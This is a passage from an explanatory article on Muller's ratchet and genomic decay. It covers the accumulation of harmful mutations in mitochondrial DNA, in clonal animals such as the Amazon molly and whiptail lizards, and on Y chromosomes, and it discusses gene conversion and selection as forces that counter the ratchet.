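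Mitochondrial DNA has a small effective population size. A breeding pair has four copies of each ordinary nuclear chromosome but passes on only the mother's mitochondrial DNA, so theory predicts a quarter of the nuclear size. The real figure can be lower. Silent diversity in the fly's mitochondrial genes is only 0.16 times that on its ordinary chromosomes. In the water flea *Daphnia pulex*, the mitochondrial effective size is about 2.5 per cent of the nuclear one, according to *Genetic Diversity, Heteroplasmy, and Recombination in Mitochondrial Genomes of Daphnia pulex*.

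### Signs of damage and signs of selection

Transfer RNAs are small folded molecules that bring amino acids to the ribosome. In 1996, Michael Lynch compared those encoded by the mitochondrial genome, which is clonal, with those encoded by the nuclear genome, which recombines. As Loewe summarises it, the stability of the folded molecules suggests that relatively more slightly harmful mutations have become fixed in mitochondria than in the nucleus. Like Lambert and Moran's similar evidence from the ribosomal RNA of endosymbionts, this leaves open how much the mutations reduce fitness.

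Later studies tested whether selection is weaker in mitochondria. Cooper and colleagues used the neutrality index, which takes the ratio of protein-changing to silent differences among individuals of one species and divides it by the same ratio between that species and a relative. If selection played no part, the two ratios would be equal. Mildly harmful mutations raise the ratio within the species because they can persist for a while in a few individuals, but they rarely spread to everyone and so add little to the ratio between species. An index above one therefore suggests that mildly harmful mutations are present and being removed.

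In humans the index was 1.48 for mitochondrial genes and 1.57 for nuclear ones. In flies it was 1.67 for mitochondrial genes and 1.39 for genes on ordinary chromosomes, but this difference was at most weakly significant. Only the fly's X chromosome clearly differed, at 1.02, probably because beneficial mutations are more common there.

Earlier work had reported a much larger gap between the two genomes, but part of that gap may have come from small samples. When Cooper and colleagues calculated the index for one human mitochondrial gene from only three people, they got 30.7, 5.5 or 1.8, depending on which Japanese person they included. Their own comparison also has little statistical power, because animals have only 13 mitochondrial genes that code for proteins. They calculated that they would need 18 times as many genes for the smallest difference they saw to be statistically significant.

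Popadin et al. (2013), in *Purifying selection in mammalian mitochondrial protein-coding genes is highly effective*, reached the same conclusion for mammals and attributed it to the harm that new protein-changing mutations do. This would explain how selection can be equally effective in a smaller population, since its power against a mutation depends on N × s. Selection is as effective against a mutation that reduces fitness by 0.16 per cent in a population of 2,500 as against one that reduces it by 0.04 per cent in a population of 10,000. Mitochondrial proteins also change slowly given the high mutation rate of their genes. Cooper and colleagues cite estimates that omega in mammals is 2 to 15 times lower for mitochondrial genes than for nuclear ones.

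Population size affects how readily harmful mutations build up, even in the same genes. *Accumulation of slightly deleterious mutations in mitochondrial protein-coding genes* compared all 13 genes in 110 mammal species, using body mass as a stand-in for population size because large animals are usually fewer. Slightly harmful mutations accumulated more readily in large mammals. So selection in mitochondria is strong on average, but it fails to remove some harmful mutations in small populations.

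### Loewe's estimate for the human line

Whether that damage could drive a species extinct depends on how fast it builds up. An early model by Gabriel and colleagues included selection among the mitochondrial genomes inside an individual but left out selection among individuals, so it could not give an extinction time for a large population. Loewe instead treated each woman as having a single mitochondrial genome and applied Haigh's model to the population of women. The table gives his inputs.

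| Input | Central value | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Effective number of women | 15,800 | 5,000–50,000 |
| Daughters a woman without load could raise to maturity | 10 | 8–12 |
| Years per generation | 15 | 10–20 |
| Years without recombination | 10 million | 5–20 million |
| Dangerous mutations per genome per generation (U) | 0.03 | 0.01–0.1 |

He chose 10 million years because the closest relatives of humans with signs of mitochondrial recombination are Old World monkeys, whose line separated from the human one 23 or 31 million years ago. The reduction in fitness from each mutation, s, is the least certain quantity, so he calculated the extinction time across the whole range from nearly harmless to lethal. He did this with formulas and more than 23,000 simulations, which volunteers ran on over 300 computers.

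The calculation assumes, as in the meltdown model of Lynch and colleagues, that a population whose women could each raise ten daughters starts to shrink when fitness falls to a tenth of its starting value. If each click lowers fitness by 0.5 per cent, this takes 459 clicks, since 0.995^459 is about 0.1. With U = 0.03 and s = 0.005, the average woman carries six mutations and the least-loaded class has about 39 members, for which Haigh's fitted formula gives a click roughly every 550 generations. Multiplying 459 clicks by 550 generations and 15 years gives 3.8 million years.

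Loewe's simulations are consistent with this rough figure. For U = 0.03, the shortest time to extinction was about 3 million years, for mutations that each reduced fitness by 0.1 to 0.7 per cent. Mutations that each reduced fitness by 0.02 to 0.8 per cent could drive the line extinct within 10 million years.

The danger disappears outside this range. If each mutation lowered fitness by 1 per cent, the least-loaded class would have nearly 800 members, and clicks would be too rare to matter. If each lowered it by 0.01 per cent, the decline would take about 23,000 clicks. Even if every such mutation became fixed, one every 33 generations, that would take more than 11 million years.

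Loewe calls the survival of the human line a genomic decay paradox, his term for a lineage being older than the best available model predicts is possible.

### How solid the paradox is

The result depends mainly on U, which Loewe estimated in several ways. He counted about 10,000 letters where a mutation might do harm. Studies of relatives with a known family tree had found 4 mutations in the equivalent of 2.77 million letters passed from mother to child, which implies a U of 0.014 potentially harmful mutations per genome per generation. With only four mutations, chance alone could put the true rate anywhere from about a quarter of this estimate to two and a half times it. Variation among 53 people gave 0.020, and an estimate scaled up from the control region, a fast-changing stretch that regulates the genome, gave 0.11.

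Only some of these mutations fall in the dangerous range of s. Most of the estimates Loewe drew from published data put the share between 15 and 43 per cent, though others ran from 7 to 98 per cent. If we take the family rate, add the 0.015 he allows for harmful mutations in the control region and multiply the sum by 15 to 43 per cent, U is between 0.004 and 0.012, at or below the bottom of his range. At the lowest mutation rates he considers credible, the shortest extinction time is about 100 million years, so there is no paradox.

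A comparison with chimpanzees also suggests that the central estimate is too fast. Species comparisons miss the mutations that selection removed but record those that became fixed, and in this model each click of the ratchet fixes about one harmful mutation. In the example with s = 0.005, the human line would have fixed about 600 harmful mutations in the 5 million years that Loewe allows since the split from chimpanzees. The counts he uses suggest that only roughly 100 to 200 protein changes became fixed in the human line in that time, plus an unknown number of harmful changes in RNA genes.

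Mutations near the top of the dangerous range are harder to rule out. If each reduces fitness by 0.8 per cent, fewer than 300 clicks would cause extinction, and a line heading for extinction in 10 million years would have fixed only about 145 of these mutations in the last five million years. But then nearly every protein change would have to be harmful, which seems unlikely.

Nevertheless, there is good evidence for mutations of intermediate harm. Omega is 5 to 7.5 per cent between human and chimpanzee mitochondrial genes, but the equivalent ratio among living people is about 13 per cent. Some protein changes are therefore mild enough to persist in a population for a while but harmful enough for selection to remove them eventually. The paradox probably means that the simple model leaves out something that slows the ratchet, rather than that extinction is coming.

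The pattern of mutation may supply some of the missing factors. If most new mutations occur at a few unstable letters, those letters also mutate back often, and the rest of the genome decays much more slowly than the average rate implies. Family lines might also differ in their mutation rates, so that those with low rates replace those with high rates, which die out. Loewe is more doubtful about ordinary back mutations, because with U = 0.05 and s = 0.01 only about 2 per cent of the genome would have changed by the time of extinction, so a new mutation would rarely hit a letter that needed repair.

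### How a bottleneck sorts good copies from bad

Haigh's model includes only competition between individuals, but mitochondrial genomes compete at three levels. Copies compete inside a cell, where a copy that replicates faster can spread even if it produces less energy. Cells compete to become the eggs that a woman releases. Women differ in how many daughters they raise. Selection among cells and among women works only if they differ in the share of defective copies they carry, and a bottleneck creates these differences, as it does among aphids that inherit damaged *Buchnera*.

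Suppose that 30 per cent of a mother's copies of mitochondrial DNA have a broken gene, and that a woman's number of surviving daughters falls in proportion to her share of defective copies, reaching half the healthy number when all are defective. If each daughter's supply came from 10 randomly chosen copies, selection among the daughters would lower the average share from 30 to about 28.8 per cent in one generation. With 200 founding copies, the drop would be a twentieth as large, to 29.94 per cent. The real difference may be greater, because cells often work normally until the defective share passes a threshold. If every daughter has about 30 per cent and the threshold is higher, selection cannot act.

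Small bottlenecks harmed laboratory bacteria and viruses because the researchers kept the resulting lines from competing. Kibota and Lynch carried forward all 50 of their *E. coli* lines, however slowly each grew. If the lines had gained an average of 1.3 harmful mutations each, about 14 would still have had none, and the researchers could have replaced the others with copies of those 14. Something similar happens in every generation of an animal population. Egg cells with poor mitochondria may die, women with poor mitochondria may raise fewer daughters, and the descendants of healthier cells and women take their place.

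But sorting ends once all of a woman's copies are alike. Any mutation they carry is then part of her genome, as in Haigh's model, and selection among women has to remove it. Whether it can depends on the effective number of women.

### Selection between mother and offspring

Stewart, Freyer and colleagues (2008), in *Strong Purifying Selection in Transmission of Mammalian Mitochondrial DNA*, tested whether defective copies disappear as mothers pass mitochondrial DNA to their young. They used "mutator mice", in which the enzyme that copies mitochondrial DNA has been altered so that it cannot proofread, and random mutations build up as a result. They then followed the mutations through the female line. Protein-changing mutations disappeared quickly, and the pattern of surviving mutations closely resembled the natural variation among people.

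Silent mutations served as a control, because chance alone would have made silent and non-silent mutations decline equally. The experiment is therefore strong evidence for purifying selection within a few generations, but weaker evidence about the mutations that matter most for the ratchet. A mutation that lowers its carriers' fitness by 0.5 per cent would become only about 3 per cent rarer in six generations, a change almost impossible to detect in a mouse pedigree. The mutations that selection removed so quickly must mostly have had larger effects.

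This selection may happen in the ovary. Loewe reports that a human female forms about 7 million egg cells before birth and that only about 350 of them, or 0.005 per cent, ever reach ovulation. Mitochondria help to trigger the programmed death of cells, so egg cells with faulty mitochondria could be more likely to die. Discarding an egg cell reduces a woman's reproductive success far less than losing a child, so this would remove bad copies with little harm.

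*Purifying selection in mitochondria, free-living and obligate intracellular proteobacteria* mentions the same process as one possible reason why mitochondrial genes change less than the matching bacterial genes. Another is that mitochondrial proteins may have to fit more partners, which leaves them less freedom to change. One protein complex in mammalian mitochondria has 45 parts, compared with 14 in the bacterial version.

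Egg loss does not remove every severe mitochondrial mutation. Families pass some on, and genetic mitochondrial disease affects between 1 in 2,000 and 1 in 5,000 births. Egg loss is probably even less effective against mild mutations. Researchers measured the family mutation rates between mothers and their children, so those rates already exclude the mutations that egg loss had removed. Loewe concludes that egg loss surely slows the decay but cannot resolve the paradox, because his values of U already include its effect.

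Selection could also act in later generations. About half of the new mutations in family studies are still heteroplasmies, and a later bottleneck could remove these along with the egg cells or women that carry them. This would also help explain why family studies find more mutations than comparisons between species do. But repeated mutation and back mutation at a few unstable letters would produce the same discrepancy, and the family counts are not enough to distinguish the two explanations.

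### Repair from the nucleus

A change in a nuclear gene can also offset a mitochondrial defect. Nuclear genes encode most of the proteins in a mitochondrion, and many of these work in direct contact with the 13 that mitochondria make themselves. If one of those 13 changes shape, a matching change in its nuclear partner may restore the fit.

Nuclear genes can compensate for mitochondrial damage much more easily than mitochondrial genes can, because they recombine. In the example with a click every 550 generations, a mutation that offsets a 0.5 per cent loss has about a 1 per cent chance of spreading, so about 100 such mutations must arise per click. If they arise in mitochondrial DNA, those in genomes that already carry extra damage do little good, so only mutations in the line of the 39 women in the least-loaded class count. These women have about 21,000 daughters between clicks, so one daughter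 in every 215 would need a compensatory mutation. A nuclear mutation can arise in anyone and spread independently of the mitochondria around it. With equal numbers of men and women, some 17 million people are born between clicks, so one compensatory mutation in 170,000 births would be enough. That rate seems attainable, since every newborn has dozens of new nuclear mutations.

Nuclear genes can also compensate for mitochondrial mutations that harm only males. Selection on mitochondrial DNA does not oppose these mutations, because males do not pass on their mitochondria. Loewe gives the example of sperm, which depend on their mitochondria for speed. A small loss of power might reduce a man's fertility, whereas clinical disease appears only after losses of 80 per cent or more. Nuclear genes spend half their time in males, so selection favours any nuclear change that restores the sperm. In animals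 that reproduce without sex, such as some whiptail lizards, the nuclear genome is also clonal, so much of this advantage disappears.

The evidence for nuclear repair is still thin. Researchers have corrected some mitochondrial defects in cultured human cells through nuclear genes, in one case by moving a working version of the broken gene into the nucleus. Moving the gene would not work in every case, because some mitochondrial proteins are large and water-repellent and would be hard to import into mitochondria. Weaver, Rabinowitz and colleagues, who examined data from 58 mammals in *Genomic Signatures of Mitonuclear Coevolution in Mammals* (2022), note that biologists often invoke nuclear compensation but that direct evidence for it is rare. Compensation could, by the arithmetic, keep pace with the ratchet, but whether it has done so remains open.

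### Recombination in plants, fungi and some animals

The mitochondrial DNA of plants recombines often, and its sequence evolves very slowly. Fungal mitochondrial DNA also recombines. *Uniparental Inheritance and Recombination as Strategies to Avoid Competition* studied wild populations of the death cap, a poisonous mushroom. It argues that inheriting mitochondria from one parent prevents competition between different mitochondrial types, while recombination counters the ratchet. In the death cap, the product of effective population size and mutation rate was only slightly lower for mitochondria (0.00063) than for the nucleus (0.00077). A higher mutation rate could offset a smaller effective population size, so these similar values do not prove that selection works equally well in both.

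Loewe lists a baboon, a macaque and the mandrill, which are among the primates closest to humans, as species with some evidence of mitochondrial recombination. If the human line also recombined until fairly recently, the ratchet has had less time to act than he assumed. He thinks this may be impossible to test.

Recombination might also still happen in humans, but too rarely for anyone to have noticed. It would need two different mitochondrial genomes in one cell, which could happen when some of the father's mitochondria survive in the egg. Doctors have documented a few such cases. Loewe writes that very little recombination would stop the decay, but at his central mutation rate it would probably take more. If women carry an average of six harmful mutations in different places, about one recombinant in 400 has none, and each of those has a 1 per cent chance of establishing itself. Rebuilding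 the least-loaded class once per click would then take about 40,000 recombinants, or about one for every 200 daughters born. Recombination that frequent should have shown up in the searches. If the ratchet clicks more slowly, as the comparison with chimpanzees suggests, much rarer recombination would be enough.

Copies of mitochondrial genes in the nucleus are another conceivable source of intact sequence. Genes move from mitochondria to the nucleus frequently, including in humans, but movement back is at least 100,000 times rarer and has not been observed in a vertebrate. The nuclear copies also decay because selection does not maintain them, so a gene that did return would probably bring new damage with it.

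## Animals that reproduce without sex

Loewe's genomic decay paradox also applies to animals whose entire genome is clonal. A few fish, lizards, insects and worms pass all their chromosomes to their young without mixing them with a partner's. Their genomes are far larger than the 16,570 letters of human mitochondrial DNA, so they should gain harmful mutations much faster. Some of these lineages have still lasted 100,000 generations or more, and researchers have found signs of decay in only some of them.

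The Amazon molly (*Poecilia formosa*) is a fish that lives in rivers from southern Texas to eastern Mexico. All Amazon mollies are female. The species probably began with a single mating between two other species, *P. latipinna* and *P. mexicana*, about 100,000 years ago. Every Amazon molly therefore has one set of chromosomes from each species, and she passes on both. Her eggs need sperm to start developing, so she mates with males of related species, but enzymes in the egg normally destroy the male's DNA.

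### The extinction predicted in 2008

In *Quantifying the threat of extinction from Muller's ratchet* (2008), Loewe and Lamatsch repeated for the Amazon molly the kind of calculation Loewe had made for human mitochondria. They assumed an effective population of 316,000 females, one generation a year, and up to 500 young per female without mutational load. The table gives the shortest extinction times they found for different mutation rates.

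| U | Shortest time to extinction (years) | Harm per mutation (s) in that case |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | about 300 | about 0.1 |
| 0.5 | about 5,000 | 0.005–0.05 |
| 0.1 | about 50,000 | 0.005–0.01 |
| 0.05 | about 200,000 | about 0.005 |
| 0.01 | about 3 million | about 0.001 |

Their best estimate of U was 0.4 harmful mutations per generation, or 0.2 in each of the two sets of chromosomes. At that rate the molly should have died out within a few thousand years.

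Haigh's model explains why the decline is so fast. With U = 0.5 and s = 0.01, the average fish would carry 50 harmful mutations at mutation-selection balance, and the expected size of the least-loaded class would be 316,000 × e^(−50), or practically zero. Even ten million females would not be enough to keep that class stable. If a female without any load could raise 500 young, her lineage would stop replacing itself after about 620 clicks, since 0.99^620 is about 1/500. Extinction after 5,000 years therefore means about one click every eight generations.

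Living Amazon mollies don't appear to be in decline. Loewe and Lamatsch report that the females carry about as many embryos as those of *P. mexicana* and have about as many parasites as their sexual relatives. The paradox of the species' survival would disappear if U, the number of harmful mutations per genome per generation, were below about 0.05, but Loewe and Lamatsch thought such a low rate was hardly compatible with the evidence.

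Loewe and Lamatsch considered several other ways the mollies might escape the ratchet. Some of the male's DNA occasionally survives in the egg. A few mollies carry tiny extra chromosomes from a male, each about 1 per cent of a genome, and others have a complete third set of chromosomes. This DNA could supply intact genes, but Loewe and Lamatsch knew of no evidence that a steady flow of male genes replaces damaged ones.

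Exchange between a molly's own two sets of chromosomes was another possible way to stop the ratchet. To find its maximum effect, Loewe and Lamatsch assumed completely free exchange, as in an animal that fertilises its own eggs. A new mutation then soon ends up on both copies or on neither, and the fish behaves as if it had a single genome with U = 0.2. The model still predicted extinction before the present day. They concluded that such exchange could not stop the ratchet without new genes from outside.

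### Two genomes from one fish

Researchers published the first Amazon molly genome in 2018. According to *Sex chromosomes in meiotic, hemiclonal, clonal and polyploid hybrid vertebrates*, even the genes that an all-female clone no longer uses, such as those for making sperm, were intact. This is limited evidence of good health, because selection no longer protects these genes and they should decay whether or not the ratchet is turning. The species may be too young for much decay to show. The 2018 sequence also merged the two sets of chromosomes into one composite, so researchers could not use it to follow each set separately.

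LMU's *How a clonal fish avoids genetic decay* (2026) describes a study in *Nature* that overcame this problem. An international team led by Edward Ricemeyer, a computational biologist at LMU Munich, read the DNA of one female in long pieces and compared them with DNA from the two parental species. Certain strings of 21 letters occur in only one of those species, so the team used them to sort the pieces into a *latipinna* set and a *mexicana* set. They then assembled each set separately, which produced two genomes from one fish.

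Researchers assembled a genome for each parental species of the Amazon molly and, using the guppy as an outside reference, reconstructed the ancestor that each of the molly's two chromosome sets shares with its sexual counterpart. Since that ancestor, the molly's *latipinna* set has gained 1.31 changes per thousand DNA letters, compared with 0.87 in the sexual *P. latipinna*. The molly's *mexicana* set has gained 2.37, compared with 2.21 in the sexual *P. mexicana*. Both clonal sets have therefore changed faster than their sexual counterparts, as theory predicts for chromosomes that no longer recombine, a pattern geneticists call the Meselson effect. This is evidence against an unusually low mutation rate as the explanation for the molly's survival.

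However, omega was almost the same on the clonal and sexual branches. Among mutations present on only one of a molly's two sets of chromosomes, those likely to break a gene were 47 per cent less common than expected from the number of harmless mutations. This suggests that purifying selection still removes some of the most harmful ones.

The omega comparison is probably less sensitive than it looks. The ancestor that a molly set shares with the sequenced sexual fish may have lived long before the hybrid mating, and changes from that earlier, sexual period would dilute any rise in omega that began with cloning. This matters most for the *mexicana* set, which has far more changes. Part of that excess is recent, though. In all 19 mollies the team compared, the *mexicana* set had changed more than the *latipinna* set since the fish's last common ancestor, although both sets had always been in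 the same fish. The team attributes this to different mutation rates, which probably depend on the DNA sequences themselves.

### How gene conversion restores a lost class

Suppose a molly has a broken gene on her *latipinna* set of chromosomes and a working copy on her *mexicana* set. While a cell that will become an egg copies its DNA, a strand breaks near the fault. The cell repairs the break using the matching stretch of the *mexicana* set as a template, which overwrites the fault. The daughter from that egg has two working copies of the gene and one fewer harmful mutation than her mother. In Haigh's model, a daughter cannot have fewer mutations than her mother without a back mutation. If the mother belonged to the least-loaded class just after a click of the ratchet, her daughter has restored the class that was lost.

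The break can just as easily happen on the *mexicana* set. The cell then overwrites the working gene with the defective one, and the daughter has no working copy. If both directions are equally likely, conversion leaves the average number of harmful mutations unchanged.

Conversion can even lower average fitness at first. Many harmful mutations are recessive, so one working copy hides most of the damage. Suppose one broken copy lowers fitness by 2 per cent and two lower it by 10 per cent. Before conversion, the fish has a fitness of 0.98. Afterwards, half the converted daughters have a fitness of 1 and half have 0.9, an average of 0.95. Selection soon eliminates the lines with two broken copies, while each restored fish has about a 4 per cent chance that her descendants will take over. The exchange among the ten genomes depended on selection in the same way.

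Selection can do little about very mild mutations even after conversion, and Loewe and Lamatsch expected these mutations to keep the ratchet turning. Conversion also cannot restore a gene once both copies are broken in every fish, because no working template is left.

Any clone whose two chromosome sets become identical risks exposing recessive damage. Amini and Bracht (2025), in *Gain and Loss of Heterozygosity in the Genome of the Asexual Nematode* *Halicephalobus mephisto*, studied a worm from a South African gold mine, 1.3 kilometres underground. About 7 per cent of its genome is now identical on both sets. One identical stretch is more than a million letters long, too long for ordinary gene conversion, so they suspect a rare episode of sexual-style recombination in an ancestor. They found no new losses of variation between a mother and two of her daughters. Some other clonal animals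 largely avoid such losses. The clonal raider ant still recombines its chromosomes, but it passes on the matching recombined pieces together, so its offspring lose practically no variation.

### What the molly's conversions show

Ricemeyer's team could detect gene conversion because the two parental species differ at many fixed positions. Where every *P. latipinna* has a G and every *P. mexicana* an A, a molly should have one of each. If she has two Gs, and the same happens at two or more neighbouring positions, conversion has probably overwritten her *mexicana* set there. Such stretches covered an average of 46 million letters per fish, or 6.3 per cent of the genome. About 20 per cent of the genome had undergone conversion in at least one of the 19 fish. Overall, neither set overwrote the other more often. Crossing over, the exchange of long chromosome pieces that is normal in sexual reproduction,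 was much rarer, with only one instance in the sequenced fish.

The team then looked for places in the mollies' genomes where conversion had followed a new mutation. Conversion had restored the original letter in 178,605 cases and put the new letter on both sets of chromosomes in only 16,801. They take this more than tenfold difference as a sign of selection. Selection is unlikely to account for all of it, because most new mutations in a fish genome probably have little or no effect, and for those the two outcomes should be about equally common. Repair that favours G and C could also contribute. Mutation tends to turn these letters into A and T, so the repair would restore the original letter more often than chance, whether or not the mutation was harmful.

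A comparison between severe and mild mutations is better evidence of selection. The odds that gene conversion had eliminated a mutation were 2.2 times as high for mutations likely to break a gene, and 1.4 times as high for those that only altered a protein, as for those with the least predicted effect. A bias in repair would not obviously depend on how much harm a mutation does.

One part of the result fits less well with the idea that selection removed the fish with two broken copies. If it had, mutations likely to break a gene should rarely have spread to both sets, but the odds that they had were only about 5 per cent lower than for the mutations with the least predicted effect. New mutations as a group, by contrast, were much less likely to have spread than variants inherited from the parental species.

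Conversion may also have helped the molly in ways largely unrelated to the ratchet. Genes from two species don't always work well together, and conversion can leave a hybrid with only one species' version. The team found conversion more often in regulatory DNA that seemed to have been beneficial in the species it came from. Conversions that changed proteins were concentrated in immune genes, where new combinations may help against parasites.

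### How much conversion is enough

Kopčak and Hartfield (2026), in *High Levels of Mitotic Gene Conversion*, calculated how often conversion has to happen to clear harmful mutations from a clone. Their first model follows one gene in a population too large for chance to matter. The harmful version of the gene arises at rate μ. One copy of it costs a share h of the full harm s, and γ is the chance per generation that conversion overwrites a given site. For a population that never has sex, the frequency of the harmful version settles at

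p = μ / [s(F + h − Fh)], where F = γ / [γ + (1 − γ)s].

F measures how far conversion has replaced individuals that have one good and one bad copy with individuals that have two matching copies. Without conversion, F is 0 and p is μ/(hs), because selection acts only on the partial harm of a single bad copy. When conversion is very frequent, F approaches 1 and p approaches μ/s, because selection acts on the full harm of two bad copies.

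If a harmful mutation has a selection coefficient of s = 0.01 and a dominance coefficient of h = 0.2, gene conversion makes it only 0.4 per cent rarer when it overwrites a site once in 100,000 generations, and 13 per cent rarer when it does so once in 2,500 generations. For an almost completely recessive mutation, with h = 0.01, the reductions are 9 and 79 per cent. Conversion therefore helps most against mutations whose harm is almost entirely hidden by a single working copy.

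This model leaves out chance, so it has no ratchet. Kopčak and Hartfield also simulated 5,000 clonal individuals with 25 million letters in each set of chromosomes and about 0.2 new harmful mutations per individual. Over 60,000 generations, fitness fell sharply unless conversion was frequent. Fitness was about as high as in a sexual population when conversion overwrote each site at least once in 2,500 generations, a rate of 4 × 10⁻⁴. They suggest that a tenth of that rate could still prevent mutations from accumulating. Most measured rates lie between 10⁻⁷ and 10⁻⁵, although one estimate for rice, which also counts crossovers, is around 10⁻². Kopčak and Hartfield conclude that conversion is usually too rare to clear harmful mutations on a large scale.

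Natural selection may not keep the rate of gene conversion high either. When simulations let the rate evolve freely, fitness settled at just under half its original value, whatever the starting rate. That was an improvement for populations that began with little conversion and a loss for those that began with a lot. Kopčak and Hartfield suspect that selection for a high rate weakens once conversion has removed most of the harmful mutations.

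The molly's gene conversion rate seems low. If 6.3 per cent of its genome has undergone conversion in about 100,000 generations, the rate is roughly 6 × 10⁻⁷ per site per generation, some 600 times below the level that restored fitness in the simulations. This estimate leaves out very short conversions and those that selection has removed, but including them would probably not raise it by a factor of hundreds.

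A low rate of conversion matters less in a large population. If every one of 316,000 mollies had the same broken gene on one set, conversion at this rate would produce a restored fish about once every ten generations. The descendants of one such fish would take over about every 250 generations if the restored gene gave a 2 per cent advantage, or about every 5,000 if it gave 0.1 per cent. The actual wait is longer, because a restored gene is of little use in a fish with many other harmful mutations, and most fish would have many at the mutation rates Loewe and Lamatsch estimated. Kopčak and Hartfield saw hints that larger populations need less conversion, but they simulated no more than 10,000 individuals. Conversion could plausibly slow the ratchet in the molly, but whether it is enough to explain the species' survival remains uncertain.

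### A lizard with more harmful changes

The whiptail lizard *Aspidoscelis tesselatus* is also an all-female hybrid, but it reproduces without sperm. It arose from a single mating about 360,000 years ago. Such lizards double their chromosomes before making eggs, and each chromosome pairs and exchanges pieces with its own identical copy. The exchange has almost no effect on the sequence, so the lizard's chromosomes are in practice as clonal as the molly's.

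Müller, Rivera and colleagues (2026), in *Mutation accumulation in a hybrid parthenogenetic vertebrate*, compared the genes active in the livers of five of these lizards with those of the two parental species. They assigned each gene copy to the parent it came from and compared omega on the clonal and sexual branches for 579 gene sequences. Omega differed significantly between the branches in 102 sequences, and in 84 of those it was higher in the clone. For all the sequences together, omega was 0.526 on the clonal branches and 0.303 on the sexual ones.

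The other 477 of the 579 sequences showed no significant difference. Omega may still have differed in some of them, because the test has little power to detect a difference in a short gene with only a few changes. Some of the 579 are the same gene from different lizards, so they are not all independent. To check whether the difference went beyond the normal variation among whiptails, Müller and colleagues added three other sexual species, for which they had 43 genes in common. Omega differed significantly in 14 of these genes, and in 12 of those it was higher in the clone.

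Müller and colleagues also simulated clonal and sexual populations to see whether population size could explain the pattern. When the clone had the same population size as its parents, none of the 700 simulated genes showed a significant difference. When it was smaller, 92 did, and omega was higher in the clone in 52 of those. They regard this as a close match to the real lizards, and the simulation does show that a smaller population can raise omega. But 52 of 92 is close to an even split, compared with 84 of 102 in the real lizards, which may have been subject to something that the simulation left out.

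The effects of cloning and population size are hard to separate here, as they were in Moran's study of endosymbionts. Cloning can reduce the effective population size, because selection against a harmful mutation removes the whole genome it arose in, so fewer individuals leave lasting descendants. Müller and colleagues say they cannot fully separate the ratchet's effects from those of hybrid origin, population size or species-specific selection.

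In a further test of 353 genes, selection had become weaker in 126 of the clone's genes, as expected under the ratchet, but stronger in 188. The second group included genes for copying DNA and controlling cell division. Müller and colleagues suggest that these genes may already be so vulnerable that any further damage is fatal. They also suggest that gene conversion might occur in the lizard, but testing this would require whole genomes, and they had data only on genes active in the liver.

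Studies of other clonal animals also disagree. Müller and colleagues cite higher omega in the mitochondrial genes of asexual New Zealand mud snails and in a few genes of asexual stick insects. They also cite studies that found no extra harmful mutations in the spined loach, a grasshopper and several other insects.

Some clonal animals may accumulate fewer harmful mutations because they reproduce without eggs. One strain of the flatworm *Schmidtea mediterranea* reproduces by splitting its body in two and regrowing the missing parts. Brand, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Stepwise emergence of recombination suppression precedes fissiparous asexuality*, found very few accumulated harmful mutations in this strain, although it has been asexual for 170,000 to 400,000 years. They think it has been asexual too long for a recent origin to explain the low number. An egg is a single cell, so any mutation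 it carries ends up throughout the animal. A flatworm that splits passes on many stem cells instead. Brand and colleagues suggest that healthy cells may then outcompete damaged ones inside the body, but they have not shown that this happens.

### The supposed ancient asexuals

Some groups of animals may have lived without sex for far longer. Loewe and Lamatsch give at least 40 million years for the bdelloid rotifers, freshwater animals between 0.1 and 1 millimetre long, and perhaps 100 million for some lines of oribatid mites, which live mostly in soil. Brand and colleagues note that purifying selection in some ancient asexual lineages is at least as effective as in their sexual relatives.

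Müller and colleagues suggest that asexual oribatid mites show no build-up of harmful mutations because their populations are very large. Size could be enough if U is modest. With U = 0.1 and s = 0.01, a population of ten million would have a least-loaded class of about 450 animals, and clicks would be rare. With the molly's estimated U of 0.4 and the same s, a least-loaded class of even 100 would require more than 10^19 animals. Large populations can therefore protect the mites only if they gain far fewer harmful mutations per generation than Loewe and Lamatsch assumed for the molly, or if something else also removes the mutations.

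These animals may also exchange genes undetected, which raises doubts about whether they are asexual. Kopčak and Hartfield describe a dispute over the rotifer *Adineta vaga*. One study of its genome proposed that gene conversion limits its load of harmful mutations, while another found signs that individuals exchange genes. Its egg cells also seem to start meiosis, the division that sexual animals use to make eggs and sperm, without completing it, which can make stretches of its two sets of chromosomes identical. In the mite *Oppiella nova*, males occasionally appear, but they seem to be sterile. Kopčak and Hartfield think sex is in any case rare enough in these species to justify looking for other processes that keep their load down.

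## Y chromosomes

Clonal fish and lizards differ from their sexual relatives in more than recombination, since they are also hybrids and their populations may be smaller. The Y chromosome allows a closer comparison, because its recombining counterpart is in the same cells. In mammals and many insects, females have two X chromosomes and males have an X and a Y. The two descend from a pair of ordinary chromosomes with the same genes. The X still recombines in females, but most of the Y passes from father to son as a single block. The X is an imperfect control because a population with equal numbers of males and females has three X chromosomes for every Y, so drift would be stronger on the Y even if it recombined.

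### How the human Y lost its genes

*Y chromosome evolution* (Bachtrog, 2013) describes the usual account of how X and Y chromosomes diverge. One chromosome of a pair acquires a gene that makes its carriers male. Mutations that help males but harm females do best close to that gene, because they are then passed only to sons. Selection therefore favours changes that stop recombination from separating the two. One such change is an inversion, in which a stretch of DNA breaks out and rejoins backwards, so it no longer lines up with the matching stretch on the other chromosome.

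The human Y stopped recombining in at least five steps, the first more than 240 million years ago and the last about 30 million years ago. Biologists infer this from the 16 single-copy genes that still have a counterpart on the X. The differences between the X and Y versions fall into distinct groups by size, and a larger difference means an earlier step.

According to *Sex chromosome-to-autosome transposition events counter Y-chromosome gene loss in mammals*, the Y once shared about 640 genes with the X. The human Y now has 78 protein-coding genes, compared with about 800 on the X. About 60 of the 78 are copies belonging to nine gene families with male functions, and two more moved from the X 3 to 4 million years ago. The other 16 are what remains of the genes the Y once shared with the X.

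### A young Y in a fruit fly

The human Y is too old to show how the decay began. In an ancestor of the fruit fly *Drosophila miranda*, an ordinary chromosome fused with the Y. Male fruit flies do not recombine any of their chromosomes, so the fused chromosome, called the neo-Y, stopped recombining at once. Its former partner, the neo-X, still recombines in females.

Bachtrog, Mahajan and Bracewell (2019), in *Massive gene amplification on a recently formed Drosophila Y-chromosome*, compared the neo-X and neo-Y with the same chromosome in a close relative, where it is still an ordinary chromosome with 3,087 genes. In about 1.5 million years, the neo-Y has completely lost 143 of these genes and the neo-X has lost 17. Of the 3,087 genes, 1,736 (56 per cent) still exist as single copies on both.

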